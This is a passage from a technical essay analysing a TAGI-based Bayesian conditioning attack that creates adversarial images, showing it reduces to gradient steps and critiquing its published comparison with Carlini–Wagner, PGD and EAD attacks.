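With TAGI's diagonal covariances, the first round of Nguyen and Goulet's attack changes the image exactly as one gradient step with a particular loss and step size would, although they present conditioning as an alternative to gradient descent. The derivation below needs only TAGI's published equations, but it is not Nguyen and Goulet's own.

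### From TAGI's layer rule to backpropagation

Goulet and colleagues correct each unit by adding up gain × change over the units it feeds, where the gain is the covariance of the two units divided by the variance of the later one. Suppose unit k feeds unit i through a weight with mean wᵢₖ, and let f′ₖ be the slope of the activation function at the mean of unit k. TAGI treats the weight as independent of the unit, so

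cov(zₖ, zᵢ) = var(zₖ) · f′ₖ · wᵢₖ

and the correction is

change in zₖ = sum over i of [ var(zₖ) · f′ₖ · wᵢₖ · (change in zᵢ) / var(zᵢ) ]

Now divide both sides by var(zₖ), and write d for a unit's change divided by its variance:

dₖ = f′ₖ · (sum over i of wᵢₖ · dᵢ)

The variances of the hidden units have cancelled. The remaining rule is the one backpropagation uses to pass derivatives back one layer in an ordinary network whose weights are TAGI's mean weights.

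The two calculations also start from the same numbers, if the loss is chosen to match. For an observed output o with target yₒ, conditioning gives

dₒ = (yₒ − zₒ) / Sₒ, where Sₒ = var(zₒ) + σ_V²

Outputs without a target have d = 0. Backpropagation starts from these values when the loss is

L(x) = ½ · sum over o of (yₒ − zₒ(x))² / Sₒ

and each Sₒ counts as a constant. This is a squared-error fit to the label's code of +1s and −1s, with each output weighted by its inverse variance. At the pixels, d is therefore the negative gradient of L. Multiplying by the pixel's variance turns it back into a change:

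change in pixel = −σ_X² · (derivative of L with respect to that pixel)

A ReLU unit that is off has slope 0 and passes nothing back in either calculation. Nguyen and Goulet note that convolutional networks use the same additions, multiplications and activation functions as fully connected ones, so the argument covers them too. Average pooling is linear, and so is batch normalisation if its statistics are fixed.

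A tiny network shows the cancellation in numbers. One pixel with mean 0.5 and σ_X = 0.1 feeds two ReLU units, with weights 2 and 1. The output adds half of the first unit to the whole of the second, so it equals twice the pixel. The weights are known exactly, the target is 1.5 and σ_V = 0.1. TAGI computes

| Quantity | Mean | Variance | Change | Change / variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.333 | 16.7 |
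| First hidden unit | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.333 | 8.3 |
| Second hidden unit | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.167 | 16.7 |
| Pixel | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.333 | 33.3 |

The last column follows the backpropagation rule. The value is 0.5 × 16.7 = 8.3 for the first hidden unit, 1 × 16.7 = 16.7 for the second, and 2 × 8.3 + 1 × 16.7 = 33.3 for the pixel.

The same argument applies to training. The covariance between a weight and the unit it feeds is the weight's variance times the incoming value, so each weight changes by its variance times the negative gradient of the same loss. The formulas for the means use the same multiplications and additions as a backward pass. In the 2026 paper on their software library, Nguyen and colleagues still describe TAGI as learning "without relying on gradient descent or backpropagation", which is accurate about the software because it has no automatic differentiation or optimiser.

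### The 784-pixel image again

For the linear score with 784 weights of ±0.1, the first conditioning update produces the same image as a gradient step of size 0.0528. The original score is 1 and the target is −1, so the loss ½ · (−1 − s)² has a derivative of 2 × (±0.1) = ±0.2 for each pixel. The gradient step therefore moves each pixel by ∓(0.0528 × 0.2) ≈ ∓0.01055, which matches the conditioning update. The step size is the pixel variance divided by the variance of the observation, 0.0009 / 0.017056.

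For the second update, the equivalent step size is 0.05275 instead of 0.05277. After 100 updates it has fallen only to about 0.051. Plain gradient descent with a constant step size would therefore produce almost the same sequence of images in this example.

### What the variances change

The conditioning attack differs from standard gradient attacks in its loss. Squared error pulls each output towards a specific number, even if the output is already on the correct side of zero. If the target is 1 and the output is 1.5, the residual is −0.5, so the attack uses part of the perturbation to lower the output unnecessarily. Cross-entropy doesn't pull outputs towards specific numbers, and Carlini and Wagner's loss only compares class scores. Their comparison of losses suggests that this difference could matter in practice.

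The weighting is also unusual. If one output has S = 0.02 and another has S = 0.1, a residual in the first contributes five times as much to the step as the same residual in the second. TAGI's uncertainty about the network's weights affects the attack only through this weighting. If that uncertainty is similar for all outputs, it only makes the step shorter.

Setting the step size by variances is convenient. In a linear network with known weights and one observed output, if the variances are correct, one update moves the output by the fraction var(z) / (var(z) + σ_V²) of the distance to its target. That fraction can't exceed 1, however large σ_X is, so the step never overshoots, whereas a gradient step with a fixed learning rate can.

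The guarantee no longer holds with diagonal covariances. In the tiny network, both hidden units depend on the same pixel, so their errors are perfectly correlated. TAGI leaves out this correlation and computes an output variance of 0.02 instead of the true 0.04. As a result, the pixel moves to 0.833 and the output to 1.67, past the target of 1.5. Exact conditioning would have moved the pixel to 0.7 and the output to 1.4. Overestimating the variance would instead make the step too short.

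Goulet and colleagues' experiment with y = x³, in which diagonal covariances gave the wrong output uncertainty, is therefore also evidence about step sizes. A wrong variance changes only the length of the step when one output is observed, but with several outputs it also changes the weight given to each, and so the direction of the step. It can't reverse the sign of any output's contribution, because TAGI still multiplies each output's gradient by a positive number.

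The variances also give each pixel its own step size after the first round. All pixels start with variance σ_X², but those that strongly influence the observed outputs lose variance faster, so later updates move them less. When hundreds of pixels share the influence, though, each loses very little variance per round, as in the 784-pixel example.

When the weights are uncertain, the attack also differs from descent on a single fixed function. The output variances then depend on the image, so the loss changes a little from round to round. A full gradient of the label's log-probability would include terms for how those variances change with the pixels, but the conditioning formula omits them.

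### Keeping the covariances

A conditioning step that keeps all the covariances is a different matter. Let J be the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the pixels, Σ_X the covariance matrix of the pixels, Σ_V that of the observation noise, and r the list of residuals. For a linearised network with known weights, exact conditioning changes the image by

Δ = Σ_X Jᵀ (J Σ_X Jᵀ + Σ_V)⁻¹ r

The matrix in brackets is new. Its diagonal holds the output variances, and its other entries record how far two outputs depend on the same pixels. With equal variances for all pixels and equal noise for all outputs, the formula becomes

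Δ = Jᵀ (J Jᵀ + λI)⁻¹ r, where λ = σ_V² / σ_X²

The conditioning step is a damped Gauss–Newton step. The Gauss–Newton method fits a non-linear function to data by replacing the function with its tangent and solving the resulting least-squares problem exactly. An image has far more pixels than the network has outputs, so many images would fit equally well, and the damping term λ favours those close to the starting point. *Iterated Invariant Extended Kalman Filter (IterIEKF)* states more generally that one update of the extended Kalman filter is one Gauss–Newton iteration on the objective that the iterated filter minimises.

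When λ is very large, the step is approximately Jᵀr / λ, a plain gradient step. As the noise vanishes, it becomes

Δ = Jᵀ (J Jᵀ)⁻¹ r

which is the smallest perturbation, in the L2 norm, that takes every linearised output exactly to its target.

For a single output, this noise-free step was already a well-known attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, replace a two-class classifier f with its tangent and move the image by

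r = −f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂²

They repeat this until the label changes, then lengthen the total perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. The formula is the conditioning update with σ_V = 0 and a target score of 0 instead of −1. On the 784-pixel example, it reaches the boundary in one step with the minimum distortion of 0.36. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe their method both as Newton's method for finding a root and as gradient descent with an automatically chosen step size.

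With more than two classes, DeepFool computes the distance to each linearised boundary and moves towards the nearest, which is one way to choose the label in a non-targeted attack. On a CIFAR-10 network, its average distortion was 2.3% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 2.4% for Szegedy and colleagues' optimisation and 12% for the fast gradient sign method. It took 1.1 seconds per image, compared with more than 50 for the optimisation and 0.18 for the fast gradient sign method. A closed-form step length can evidently work very well, and DeepFool computes its step length from the gradient, without using probability distributions.

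The off-diagonal entries matter when several outputs have targets, as they do in TAGI's tree of classes. Suppose 200 pixels feed two outputs. The first output gives weight 1 to the first 100 pixels and ignores the rest. The second gives weight 0.8 to the first 100 and 0.6 to the rest. Both outputs are at +1, and the false label requires the first to be negative and the second positive, so its code is (−1, +1). With no observation noise, the results are

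| Perturbation | L2 distortion | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update, diagonal covariances | 0.20 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Four updates, diagonal covariances | 0.20 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| One update, full covariances | 0.33 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shortest that reaches the boundary | 0.10 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The first diagonal update follows the gradient of the first output, which also lowers the second output below zero. The next update corrects the second output but raises the first back above zero, and both outputs have the right sign only after the fourth update. The full-covariance update reaches both targets at once because it accounts for the overlap.

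But the full update has more than three times the necessary distortion, because the code requires it to hit −1 and +1 exactly, although any negative and any positive number would work.

### Choosing the best target point

The Jacobian-induced Mahalanobis attack (JMA) of Tondi and colleagues removes that waste. It starts from the same noise-free formula but treats the target point as something to optimise. If d is the change in the outputs, the smallest perturbation that produces it has squared length

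‖Δ‖₂² = dᵀ (J Jᵀ)⁻¹ d

This is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which here counts a direction in output space as longer if the pixels have to change more to move the outputs that way. JMA looks for the smallest d, by this distance, that gives the target label. Tondi and colleagues show that this search is equivalent to a least-squares problem with non-negative unknowns, which standard solvers handle quickly. In the 200-pixel example, JMA would find the perturbation in the last row of the table.

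The solution is optimal only for the linearised network. If the full step fails to produce the target label, JMA discards it, moves a short distance ε in the same direction and computes a new Jacobian. Once a step succeeds, JMA shortens it with a six-iteration binary search between the previous image and the new one.

Tondi and colleagues attacked 200 correctly classified images per task, each with a random target. One task used an ordinary classifier of German traffic signs with one output per class. In three others, each class had a codeword of +1s and −1s spread over several outputs. These are closer to TAGI's design, which also represents a label by several outputs. The "codeword attack" in the table is an older method designed for such networks:

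| Task | Attack | Success | Error (× 10⁻⁴) | Iterations | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, one output per class | JMA | 81% | 1.6 | 51 | 7 |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 82% | 0.8 | 3,578 | 1,885 |
| Traffic signs, codewords | JMA | 98% | 1.5 | 29 | 9 |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 31% | 1.1 | 782 | 1,454 |
| | Codeword attack | 93% | 1.9 | 1,089 | 2,313 |
| CIFAR-10, codewords | JMA | 100% | 1.1 | 15 | 3 |
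| | Carlini–Wagner | 99% | 1.6 | 593 | 340 |
| | Codeword attack | 99% | 1.9 | 1,347 | 2,173 |
| MNIST, codewords | JMA | 100% | 58 | 12 | 46 |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 52% | 87 | 911 | 841 |
| | Codeword attack | 73% | 60 | 1,921 | 2,755 |

Tondi and colleagues label the error column mean square error but define it as the L2 distortion divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, which is a root-mean-square. The MNIST figures look more like true mean squares, because a root-mean-square of 0.0058 would be about one and a half brightness steps, far below what other attacks on MNIST need. The column is therefore safer for ranking the attacks than for judging how visible the changes are.

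JMA was much faster in every task, and on codewords it usually succeeded more often. On the ordinary classifier, the Carlini–Wagner attack had half the error at the same success rate. Tondi and colleagues explain that JMA tends to change all the outputs, whereas concentrating on the target's score is nearly optimal when each class has its own output. A longer step ε raised JMA's success rate on the ordinary classifier to 98% and cut the time to 2.5 seconds, but the error rose to 4.3. The iteration counts for the other two attacks cover only the last value of their penalty constant, so it is fairer to compare times.

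On a classifier with 2,000 classes, JMA succeeded on 99% of images in about 27 iterations, but each image took 446 seconds because the least-squares problem was large. The attack occasionally fails because the Jacobian loses rank after many iterations. In a task with 20 yes-or-no labels per image, JMA could reverse all 20 for only 26% of images.

These results show how much the off-diagonal terms and a free choice of target help. They don't apply to Nguyen and Goulet's attack, which has neither. JMA also computes its Jacobian by backpropagation, so it supports using more of the gradient information rather than doing without it.

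### Kalman filtering as natural gradient descent

Conditioning and gradients are also linked outside TAGI. Ollivier (2017), in *Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter*, proved that an extended Kalman filter that estimates a fixed quantity is exactly the same algorithm as online natural gradient descent.

Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to small changes in its parameters. Parameters with a large effect on the predictions get smaller steps, and the step depends much less on the parameters' units.

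The first part of the proof rewrites the filter's correction. The filter computes gain × residual. For Gaussian noise, the residual is the noise variance times the gradient of the observation's log-probability with respect to the prediction. The gain times the noise variance equals the posterior covariance times the transposed Jacobian. Together these give

new estimate = old estimate − (posterior covariance) × (gradient of the loss)

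where the loss is the negative log-probability of the observation. The second part concerns the covariance. Each observation adds its own Fisher information to the inverse of the covariance matrix, so after t observations the covariance is the inverse of an average Fisher matrix, divided by t + 1. The filter is thus natural gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/(t + 1).

The one-pixel example from the introduction confirms the formula. The network doubles the pixel, σ_V² = 0.01 and the residual is 0.5, so the negative gradient is 2 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 100. The posterior variance is 0.002, so the pixel moves by 0.002 × 100 = 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.7. At the second observation of the same label, the residual is 0.1, the negative gradient is 20 and the posterior variance is 0.00111, so the pixel moves another 0.022, the same distance as with exact conditioning.

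The attack treats the image as a fixed unknown and each round as another observation of the false label. If the weights are known and the covariances are complete, Ollivier's theorem applies to the whole loop. TAGI's diagonal version only approximates this full-covariance filter, so the theorem doesn't cover it exactly. The earlier derivation does cover it exactly, but shows only that each step follows a gradient, not that it follows the natural gradient.

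Ollivier also shows that a larger learning rate corresponds to a filter with "fading memory", which gives less weight to older observations. This helps to explain the 784-pixel example. Dropping the correlations restored almost all of the score's uncertainty after every round, so the attack behaved like a filter that gives little weight to previous rounds, and its step size hardly fell.

Ollivier cites a 1992 argument that backpropagation "is a degenerate form of the extended Kalman filter" and a 1996 result that identified the filter with Gauss–Newton descent for non-linear regression. His later paper, *The Extended Kalman Filter is a Natural Gradient Descent in Trajectory Space* (2019), extends the theorem to quantities that change over time, provided the filter assumes a particular kind of random disturbance. He warns that the equivalence does not prove that the filter converges, because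 successive observations of a moving system are not independent. Repeated copies of one false label are not independent either, so the equivalence does not guarantee that an attack will succeed.

### Finding a maximum by inference

Nguyen and Goulet's own optimisation experiment also shows how close the two approaches are. They trained a small TAGI network on noisy points from y = x³ − 3x, which has a local maximum at x = −1 and a local minimum at x = 1. To find these points, they "observed" that the derivative of the network's output was zero and updated x:

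new x = old x − [cov(y′, x) / var(y′)] · y′

Here y′ is the mean of the derivative. If x were the only source of uncertainty, the fraction would be 1/y″, where y″ is the second derivative, and the formula would be Newton's method.

This formula can end at either kind of point, so Nguyen and Goulet added a version with a chosen direction:

new x = old x + α · sign(y′) · |cov(y′, x) / var(y′) · y′|

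with α = 1 for a maximum and α = −1 for a minimum. The sign of the slope decides which way x moves, and the variances decide how far. In other words, it is gradient ascent or descent with an inferred step length. After 100 rounds with σ_X = 0.01, which took 18 seconds in all, the results were

| Starting point | No chosen direction | Seeking the maximum | Seeking the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.965 | −0.993 | 0.965 |
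| −0.25 | −0.992 | −0.992 | 0.965 |

The starting point determined the answer until a direction was chosen, after which both starts reached the point sought. But a search for the maximum from 1.9 failed with either formula, and x moved beyond 2. Nguyen and Goulet attribute this to TAGI giving a covariance the wrong sign. That can explain the first formula's failure, but the second formula ignores the covariance's sign. The shape of the curve is enough to explain the second failure, because the curve rises to the right of 1 and going uphill from 1.9 therefore leads away from −1. Ordinary gradient ascent would fail in the same way. Nguyen and Goulet acknowledge that the starting point matters, "like for gradient-based approaches".

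### How much of the claim survives

Nguyen and Goulet's claim to do without optimisation is defensible as a description of what the user does. The claim is true in a stronger sense when the network is linear, its weights are known and full covariances are used, because one update then gives the exact posterior mean. That point also minimises an objective, but the formula computes it without a search, much as a formula gives the least-squares line through a set of points.

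The published attack uses non-linear networks and diagonal covariances, so a single update is one step along a gradient and generally does not reach the posterior mean. The attack then repeats that step, as an iterative optimiser does. The user doesn't choose a loss or a learning rate, but the label code and output variances define the loss, and σ_X and σ_V set the learning rate.

The attack also gets no information about the network that a gradient attack lacks, apart from the output variances. Anyone with the mean weights and those variances could reproduce the first altered image in an ordinary deep-learning library with one forward and one backward pass. If the conditioning attack outperforms PGD or Carlini–Wagner on the same network, the cause must be its squared-error loss, its weighting of the outputs or its step sizes, all of which a gradient attack could copy.

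## Whether the conditioning attack succeeds as often as gradient attacks

Only one published experiment appears to compare the conditioning attack's success rate with those of gradient attacks. Nguyen and Goulet ran it for the 2022 journal version of their paper. Their attack clearly works, since it fooled two small, undefended networks almost every time. It is much harder to tell whether it works as well as a gradient attack, because the gradient attacks were run on different networks and the paper doesn't report distortions for any of the attacks.

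### The 2022 comparison

In the 2021 preprint, Nguyen and Goulet reported error rates only for their own attack. In the journal version, they repeated those figures, added three gradient attacks, and concluded that TAGI's adversarial examples "match the performance of existing approaches".

The MNIST network has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, followed by a layer of 150 units. The CIFAR-10 network has three convolutional layers, with 32, 32 and 64 filters, followed by a layer of 64 units. The layer sizes imply about 207,000 weights and biases for MNIST and 146,000 for CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18, itself small by current standards, has about 11 million.

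Nguyen and Goulet trained one version of each network with TAGI and attacked it by conditioning. For the gradient attacks they trained the same designs with backpropagation, using the Adam optimiser for 50 epochs with batches of 64 images and a learning rate of 0.003. The table shows error rates, meaning the share of images that the network mislabelled:

| Data | Attack | Network trained with | No attack | Targeted | Non-targeted |
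|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Conditioning | TAGI | 0.64% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| | EAD | Backpropagation | 0.62% | 100% | 100% |
| | PGD | Backpropagation | 0.62% | 96.9% | 97.5% |
| | Carlini–Wagner | Backpropagation | 0.62% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Conditioning | TAGI | 22% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| | EAD | Backpropagation | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| | PGD | Backpropagation | 22% | 100% | 100% |
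| | Carlini–Wagner | Backpropagation | 22% | 100% | 100% |

At face value, the conditioning attack succeeded more often than PGD and Carlini–Wagner on MNIST but less often than EAD. On CIFAR-10 it had the lowest success rate, by a fraction of a percentage point.

### How the gradient attacks were set up

The three gradient attacks came from advertorch, a PyTorch library of attacks, and each ran for 300 steps. EAD and Carlini–Wagner used a learning rate of 0.01 and nine rounds of search for the penalty constant, starting from 0.001. PGD almost certainly used a distortion limit of 3 and a step size of 0.1. The published table of settings appears to list these two values under EAD, but according to advertorch's documentation, EAD has neither setting and PGD has both.

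In *advertorch v0.1*, Ding, Wang and Jin (2019) ask anyone who publishes results from the library to state its version and the full attack settings. For PGD, these settings are the loss function, the distortion limit, the number of steps, the step size and whether the attack starts from a random point. Nguyen and Goulet do not state the version, the loss function or whether PGD starts from a random point. They also omit EAD's β, which determines how sparse its perturbations are.

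The settings matter most on MNIST, the only dataset where the conditioning attack had the higher success rate. Carlini and Wagner ran their attack on the first 1,000 MNIST test images, and it never failed. When Nguyen and Goulet ran it, it failed on 0.8% of images. The networks differed, and so did the number of steps. Nguyen and Goulet used 300, while the library's default is 10,000 per round of search. Rerunning the attack with more steps would show whether using too few caused the failures.

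PGD's shortfall may have a similar cause, because PGD cannot exceed its distortion limit of 3 and some combinations of image and target label may need more. On the MNIST network of Chen and colleagues, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average L2 distortion of 1.38 for the easiest target label, 1.97 for a random one and 2.64 for the hardest, so some of the hardest cases probably need more than 3. This explanation is less convincing for the non-targeted attack, which can use the easiest label. The unnamed loss function may also contribute to that attack's shortfall, since a poor choice of loss can severely weaken PGD.

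The conditioning attack has no distortion limit, and Nguyen and Goulet tuned its σ_X by experiment. They don't describe tuning the gradient attacks, which use the library's default learning rate, number of search rounds and starting constant. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to avoid this kind of uneven comparison.

### Two attacks on two networks

Suppose the Carlini–Wagner attack had been run with ideal settings. The comparison would still change two things at once, the attack and the training of the network. For targeted attacks on MNIST, Nguyen and Goulet's results fill only two of the four cells that a comparison needs:

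| | TAGI-trained network | Backpropagation-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning attack | 99.8% | not reported |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | not reported | 99.2% |

The 0.6-point difference could mean that conditioning is the stronger attack or that the TAGI-trained network is easier to fool. Similar accuracy on unaltered images does not rule out the second explanation, because equally accurate networks can differ in how far images lie from a decision boundary, and images closer to a boundary are easier to attack.

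*Attacking Bayes* (2024) tested the claim that Bayesian networks are harder to fool and rejected it. Several papers have treated this robustness as fact, and the theoretical argument for it is that Bayesian networks represent uncertainty about their own weights. The test result leaves no good reason to assume that the TAGI-trained network was harder to fool, and there is no evidence that it was easier.

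The two networks may also have represented labels differently. Nguyen and Goulet list 11 output units for both designs, the number that TAGI's tree of classes needs. The Carlini–Wagner and EAD losses compare one score per class, so the backpropagation-trained networks may have had ten outputs instead, but Nguyen and Goulet don't specify. How labels are represented can greatly affect an attack's success rate. When Tondi and colleagues represented MNIST labels as codewords, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded only 52% of the time.

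### Why success means little without distortion

A success rate is informative only together with the distortion that produced it, because adversarial examples are interesting for how small the change is. Without that limit, an attacker could replace every image with a picture of the target class and have a success rate close to 100%.

Consider two hypothetical attacks on the same five images. Attack A can fool the network with distortions of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Attack B is half as efficient and needs 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4. Their success rates depend on how much distortion the tester allows:

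| Distortion limit | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 80% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 40% |
| 2.0 | 100% | 80% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 100% |

The attacks look equally good with a limit of 2.5 or no limit, but A succeeds four times as often with a limit of 1.0.

Attacks with the same success rate can distort images by different amounts. In *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019), PGD and a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method both succeeded in 100% of non-targeted attacks on the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, but PGD's average L2 distortion was 1.80 and the repeated method's was 5.54. On MNIST, three attacks reached 100% success with average L2 distortions of 1.71, 2.49 and 2.69.

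Average distortion can also mislead when reported without the success rate, because researchers usually average over successful attacks only. In Chen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, a single-step attack had the smallest average L2 distortion, 0.19 compared with 0.71 for Carlini–Wagner, but it succeeded only 1% of the time. Its average covered only the few cases easy enough for a single step, whereas Carlini–Wagner's covered every case.

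### Judging distortion by eye

Nguyen and Goulet compared distortions by looking at the images. They printed a grid of images for each attack on each collection, with a row for each true label and a column for each target label, and judged their own images "on par" with those of the other attacks.

Two attacks could differ fourfold in L2 distortion and still look alike in print, so looking at the images is a poor way to compare them. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image moves by 0.03, or about 8 of the 255 brightness steps, the L2 distortion is √3,072 × 0.03 = 1.66, and the change would be hard to see. Chen and colleagues' average for the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 was 0.39, less than a quarter as much, which would also be hard to see. The 1.66 is only a reference point, because σ_X does not fix how far the conditioning attack moves each pixel.

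The gradient attacks are also an easy standard to meet. PGD's limit of 3 is nearly eight times the average change Chen and colleagues report for the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10. An image at that limit has a root-mean-square change of 0.054 per value, or 14 brightness steps. With a limit this large, a 100% success rate against an undefended network is unsurprising, and producing images that look no worse than PGD's is not much of an achievement.

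EAD is an odd visual benchmark for a different reason. It concentrates its changes on few pixels, so those pixels change a lot. In Chen and colleagues' own MNIST tests with β = 0.01, the library's default, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.85, most of the way from black to white. With β = 0.001, the average was 0.59 or 0.77, depending on the rule for choosing the final image. Chen and colleagues still call EAD's examples "visually indistinguishable", the phrase Nguyen and Goulet use for theirs, so it evidently covers a wide range of alterations.

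### What the error rates count

The published figures are error rates over attacked images, and they may include images that the network mislabelled before the attack. This hardly matters for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 an attack that did nothing would score 22%, and one that fooled the network on half of the images it had labelled correctly would score 22% + 39% = 61%.

Excluding images the network mislabelled before the attack makes little difference when the success rate is near 100%. The conditioning attack's non-targeted error rate of 99.9% leaves 0.1% of images correctly labelled. If the attack covered the whole test set, that is 0.1 / 78 = 0.13% of the images the network labelled correctly before the attack (78% of the set), so the success rate on those images was still about 99.9%. The same calculation lowers the targeted rate from 99.6% to 99.5%.

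More seriously, Nguyen and Goulet do not define "error rate" for targeted attacks, so their 99.8% could be the share of images that received the chosen label or the share that received any wrong label. For example, if the attacker wants the network to classify a 6 as a 7 and it classifies it as a 9, the network has made an error but the attack has failed. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) avoids both problems by attacking only correctly classified images and counting a targeted attack as successful only if the network assigns the target label.

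### How many images?

Nguyen and Goulet do not state how many images they attacked or whether they repeated the attacks. They report averages and spreads over five random runs for the paper's reinforcement-learning experiments, but no spread for the attack results.

Whether the small differences in the table are meaningful depends on how many images were attacked. If Nguyen and Goulet attacked 1,000 MNIST images with each method, the targeted conditioning attack failed on 2 and Carlini–Wagner on 8. If the two attacks were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 11% of the time. If they attacked all 10,000 test images, the split was 20 to 80, which is too uneven to plausibly be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, the targeted conditioning attack failed on 0.4% of images and the targeted gradient attacks on none. This is weak evidence of a difference if they attacked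 1,000 images (4 failures), but strong evidence if they attacked 10,000 (40 failures).

On MNIST, PGD failed 31 times in 1,000 and the conditioning attack twice, a difference too large to be sampling chance at either size. But this is also the result that the distortion limit could readily explain.

Two networks of the same design can differ in robustness because they started from different random weights. The paper describes only one network per method, so an attack's success rate across the entire test set could be unusually high or low because of the particular network used. Testing more images would not remove this uncertainty.

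It is therefore fair to say that the attacks "match" if this means that they all almost always fool an undefended network of this size. The experiment gives little support to any stronger claim, because with success rates this close to 100%, a better attack could score only slightly higher.

### No replication so far

As of late 2026, no one appears to have replicated the comparison independently or tested the conditioning attack on a larger network or on one trained to resist attacks. Nguyen and Goulet presented the paper as a poster at ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, with the same abstract and no new results. Later researchers, such as Amirkhanian and Huber, have used TAGI mainly to train networks.

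The lack of follow-up says little about whether the attack works. Few researchers use TAGI, and standard attack libraries cannot run the conditioning attack.

A replication could start from the Matlab code that Nguyen and Goulet published, which has a permissive MIT licence and needs only one extra toolbox, for statistics. But the gradient attacks ran in PyTorch, and the repository's instructions mention only Matlab, so a replicator might have to rebuild that half of the comparison from the published settings.

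### An experiment that would decide

A fair test would first fill in the empty cells. One way is to train a network with TAGI, copy its mean weights into an ordinary PyTorch network and run the gradient attacks on the copy. Both kinds of attack would then target the same function, because TAGI computes its mean outputs from the mean weights as an ordinary network does. The tester would also have to use the same rule for turning outputs into labels, and give the gradient attacks a loss that suits the tree of classes.

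The conditioning attack can also run on a network trained with backpropagation, because an ordinary network is a TAGI network whose weights have zero variance. If that network uses the same tree of classes, the attack needs no other change. By running both attacks on both networks, a tester could tell how much of an attack's success is due to the attack itself and how much to the network being easy to fool.

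All the attacks should get the same images and the same target label for each image. The test should use at least 1,000 images, all correctly classified before the attacks. Before scoring an altered image, the tester should clip its pixels to the valid range, round them to the 255 brightness steps and classify the result as an ordinary image with no pixel uncertainty. Clipping matters most for the conditioning attack, which may not clip pixels.

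The main result should be a curve of success rate at every level of distortion. For attacks with a fixed limit, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) finds the smallest limit that works on each image by a line search followed by a binary search. For the conditioning attack, the tester could save the image after every round and keep the one closest to the original that fools the network. The tester should also choose σ_X and σ_V by trying several values on separate images, and give the gradient attacks the same tuning.

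An image on which an attack fails counts as a failure at every distortion, so an attack can't improve its curve by succeeding only on easy images. Comparisons are most useful in the middle of the curve. With 1,000 images, a 50% success rate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and two attacks that both eventually reach 100% can differ there by far more than that, as A and B do in the example above. Repeating the test on several independently trained networks would show how much of a gap comes from random variation in training.

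Each attack should have the same computing budget, counted in passes as in AttackBench. Otherwise a slower attack can succeed more often just because it runs for longer.

The tester should then try harder targets, such as a larger network and a robust one. The larger network could be a ResNet-18, which researchers have already trained on CIFAR-10 with TAGI. For the robust one, the tester could take a published network trained against PGD and set its weight variances to zero, provided TAGI's formulas cover all its layers. Even the best attacks on robust networks fail on many images at the usual limits, so one attack could do better than another.

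The test should also include gradient descent with the conditioning attack's squared-error loss, output weights and step lengths. The two attacks should produce the same image in the first round, which would check the implementation. After that, only the conditioning attack updates the variance of each pixel. If the two curves coincide, those updates contribute nothing to success, and any advantage over PGD or Carlini–Wagner comes from the loss and the step lengths. If the conditioning attack needs less distortion, tracking each pixel's uncertainty has a practical benefit that no published result has yet shown.

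## What each attack costs to run

With the published settings, the conditioning attack makes at most 100 passes per image, fewer than any of the gradient attacks that Nguyen and Goulet compared it with. But each pass involves more arithmetic, and the count excludes the work of choosing settings and putting the network into a form the attack can use. Nguyen and Goulet did not time any of the attacks, so the comparison here relies mostly on counting multiplications.

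### Passes per image

Nguyen and Goulet ran PGD for 300 steps, at one pass per step. They ran Carlini–Wagner and EAD for 300 steps in each of nine rounds of search for the penalty constant, or up to 2,700 passes each. A non-targeted conditioning attack that tried all nine false labels could take up to 900 passes.

These numbers are limits that the experimenters chose. Nguyen and Goulet do not report how many passes an attack needs before the label changes. Against undefended networks, an attack can need far fewer. With ten L2 gradient steps, Chen and colleagues reached a chosen label on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they attacked. In the linear example with 784 pixels, the conditioning attack needed from 1 to 99 updates, depending on the observation noise.

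Which attack needs fewer passes therefore depends on when each one stops. PGD makes a tenth as many passes as the conditioning attack if PGD stops after ten steps and the conditioning attack runs all 100 rounds. It makes 150 times as many if it runs all 300 steps and the conditioning attack stops after two rounds.

An attacker who only wants a wrong label can stop PGD or the conditioning attack at the first success. Further PGD steps raise the loss but are not designed to reduce the distortion. Further rounds of the conditioning attack pull the outputs towards the false label's code, which increased the distortion in the linear example. The later rounds of Carlini–Wagner and EAD search for a smaller perturbation, so stopping them early gives up the main reason for using them. Rerunning PGD with ten different limits to find a smaller perturbation would take 3,000 passes, slightly more than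 Carlini–Wagner.

### Work per pass

A fully connected layer with n inputs and m outputs has nm weights. An ordinary network multiplies each weight by its incoming value on the way forward and by the derivative arriving from the next layer on the way back, for a total of 2nm multiplications. Training also needs a derivative for every weight, which takes another nm multiplications that an attack on the image can skip. *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation* (2023) uses the customary estimate for training, which is that backpropagation takes three times as much computation as a forward pass alone.

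TAGI does the same calculation for the means and a second one for the variances. TAGI's formula for the variance of a weight times an incoming value can be regrouped as

σ_w² · (σ_a² + μ_a²) + μ_w² · σ_a²

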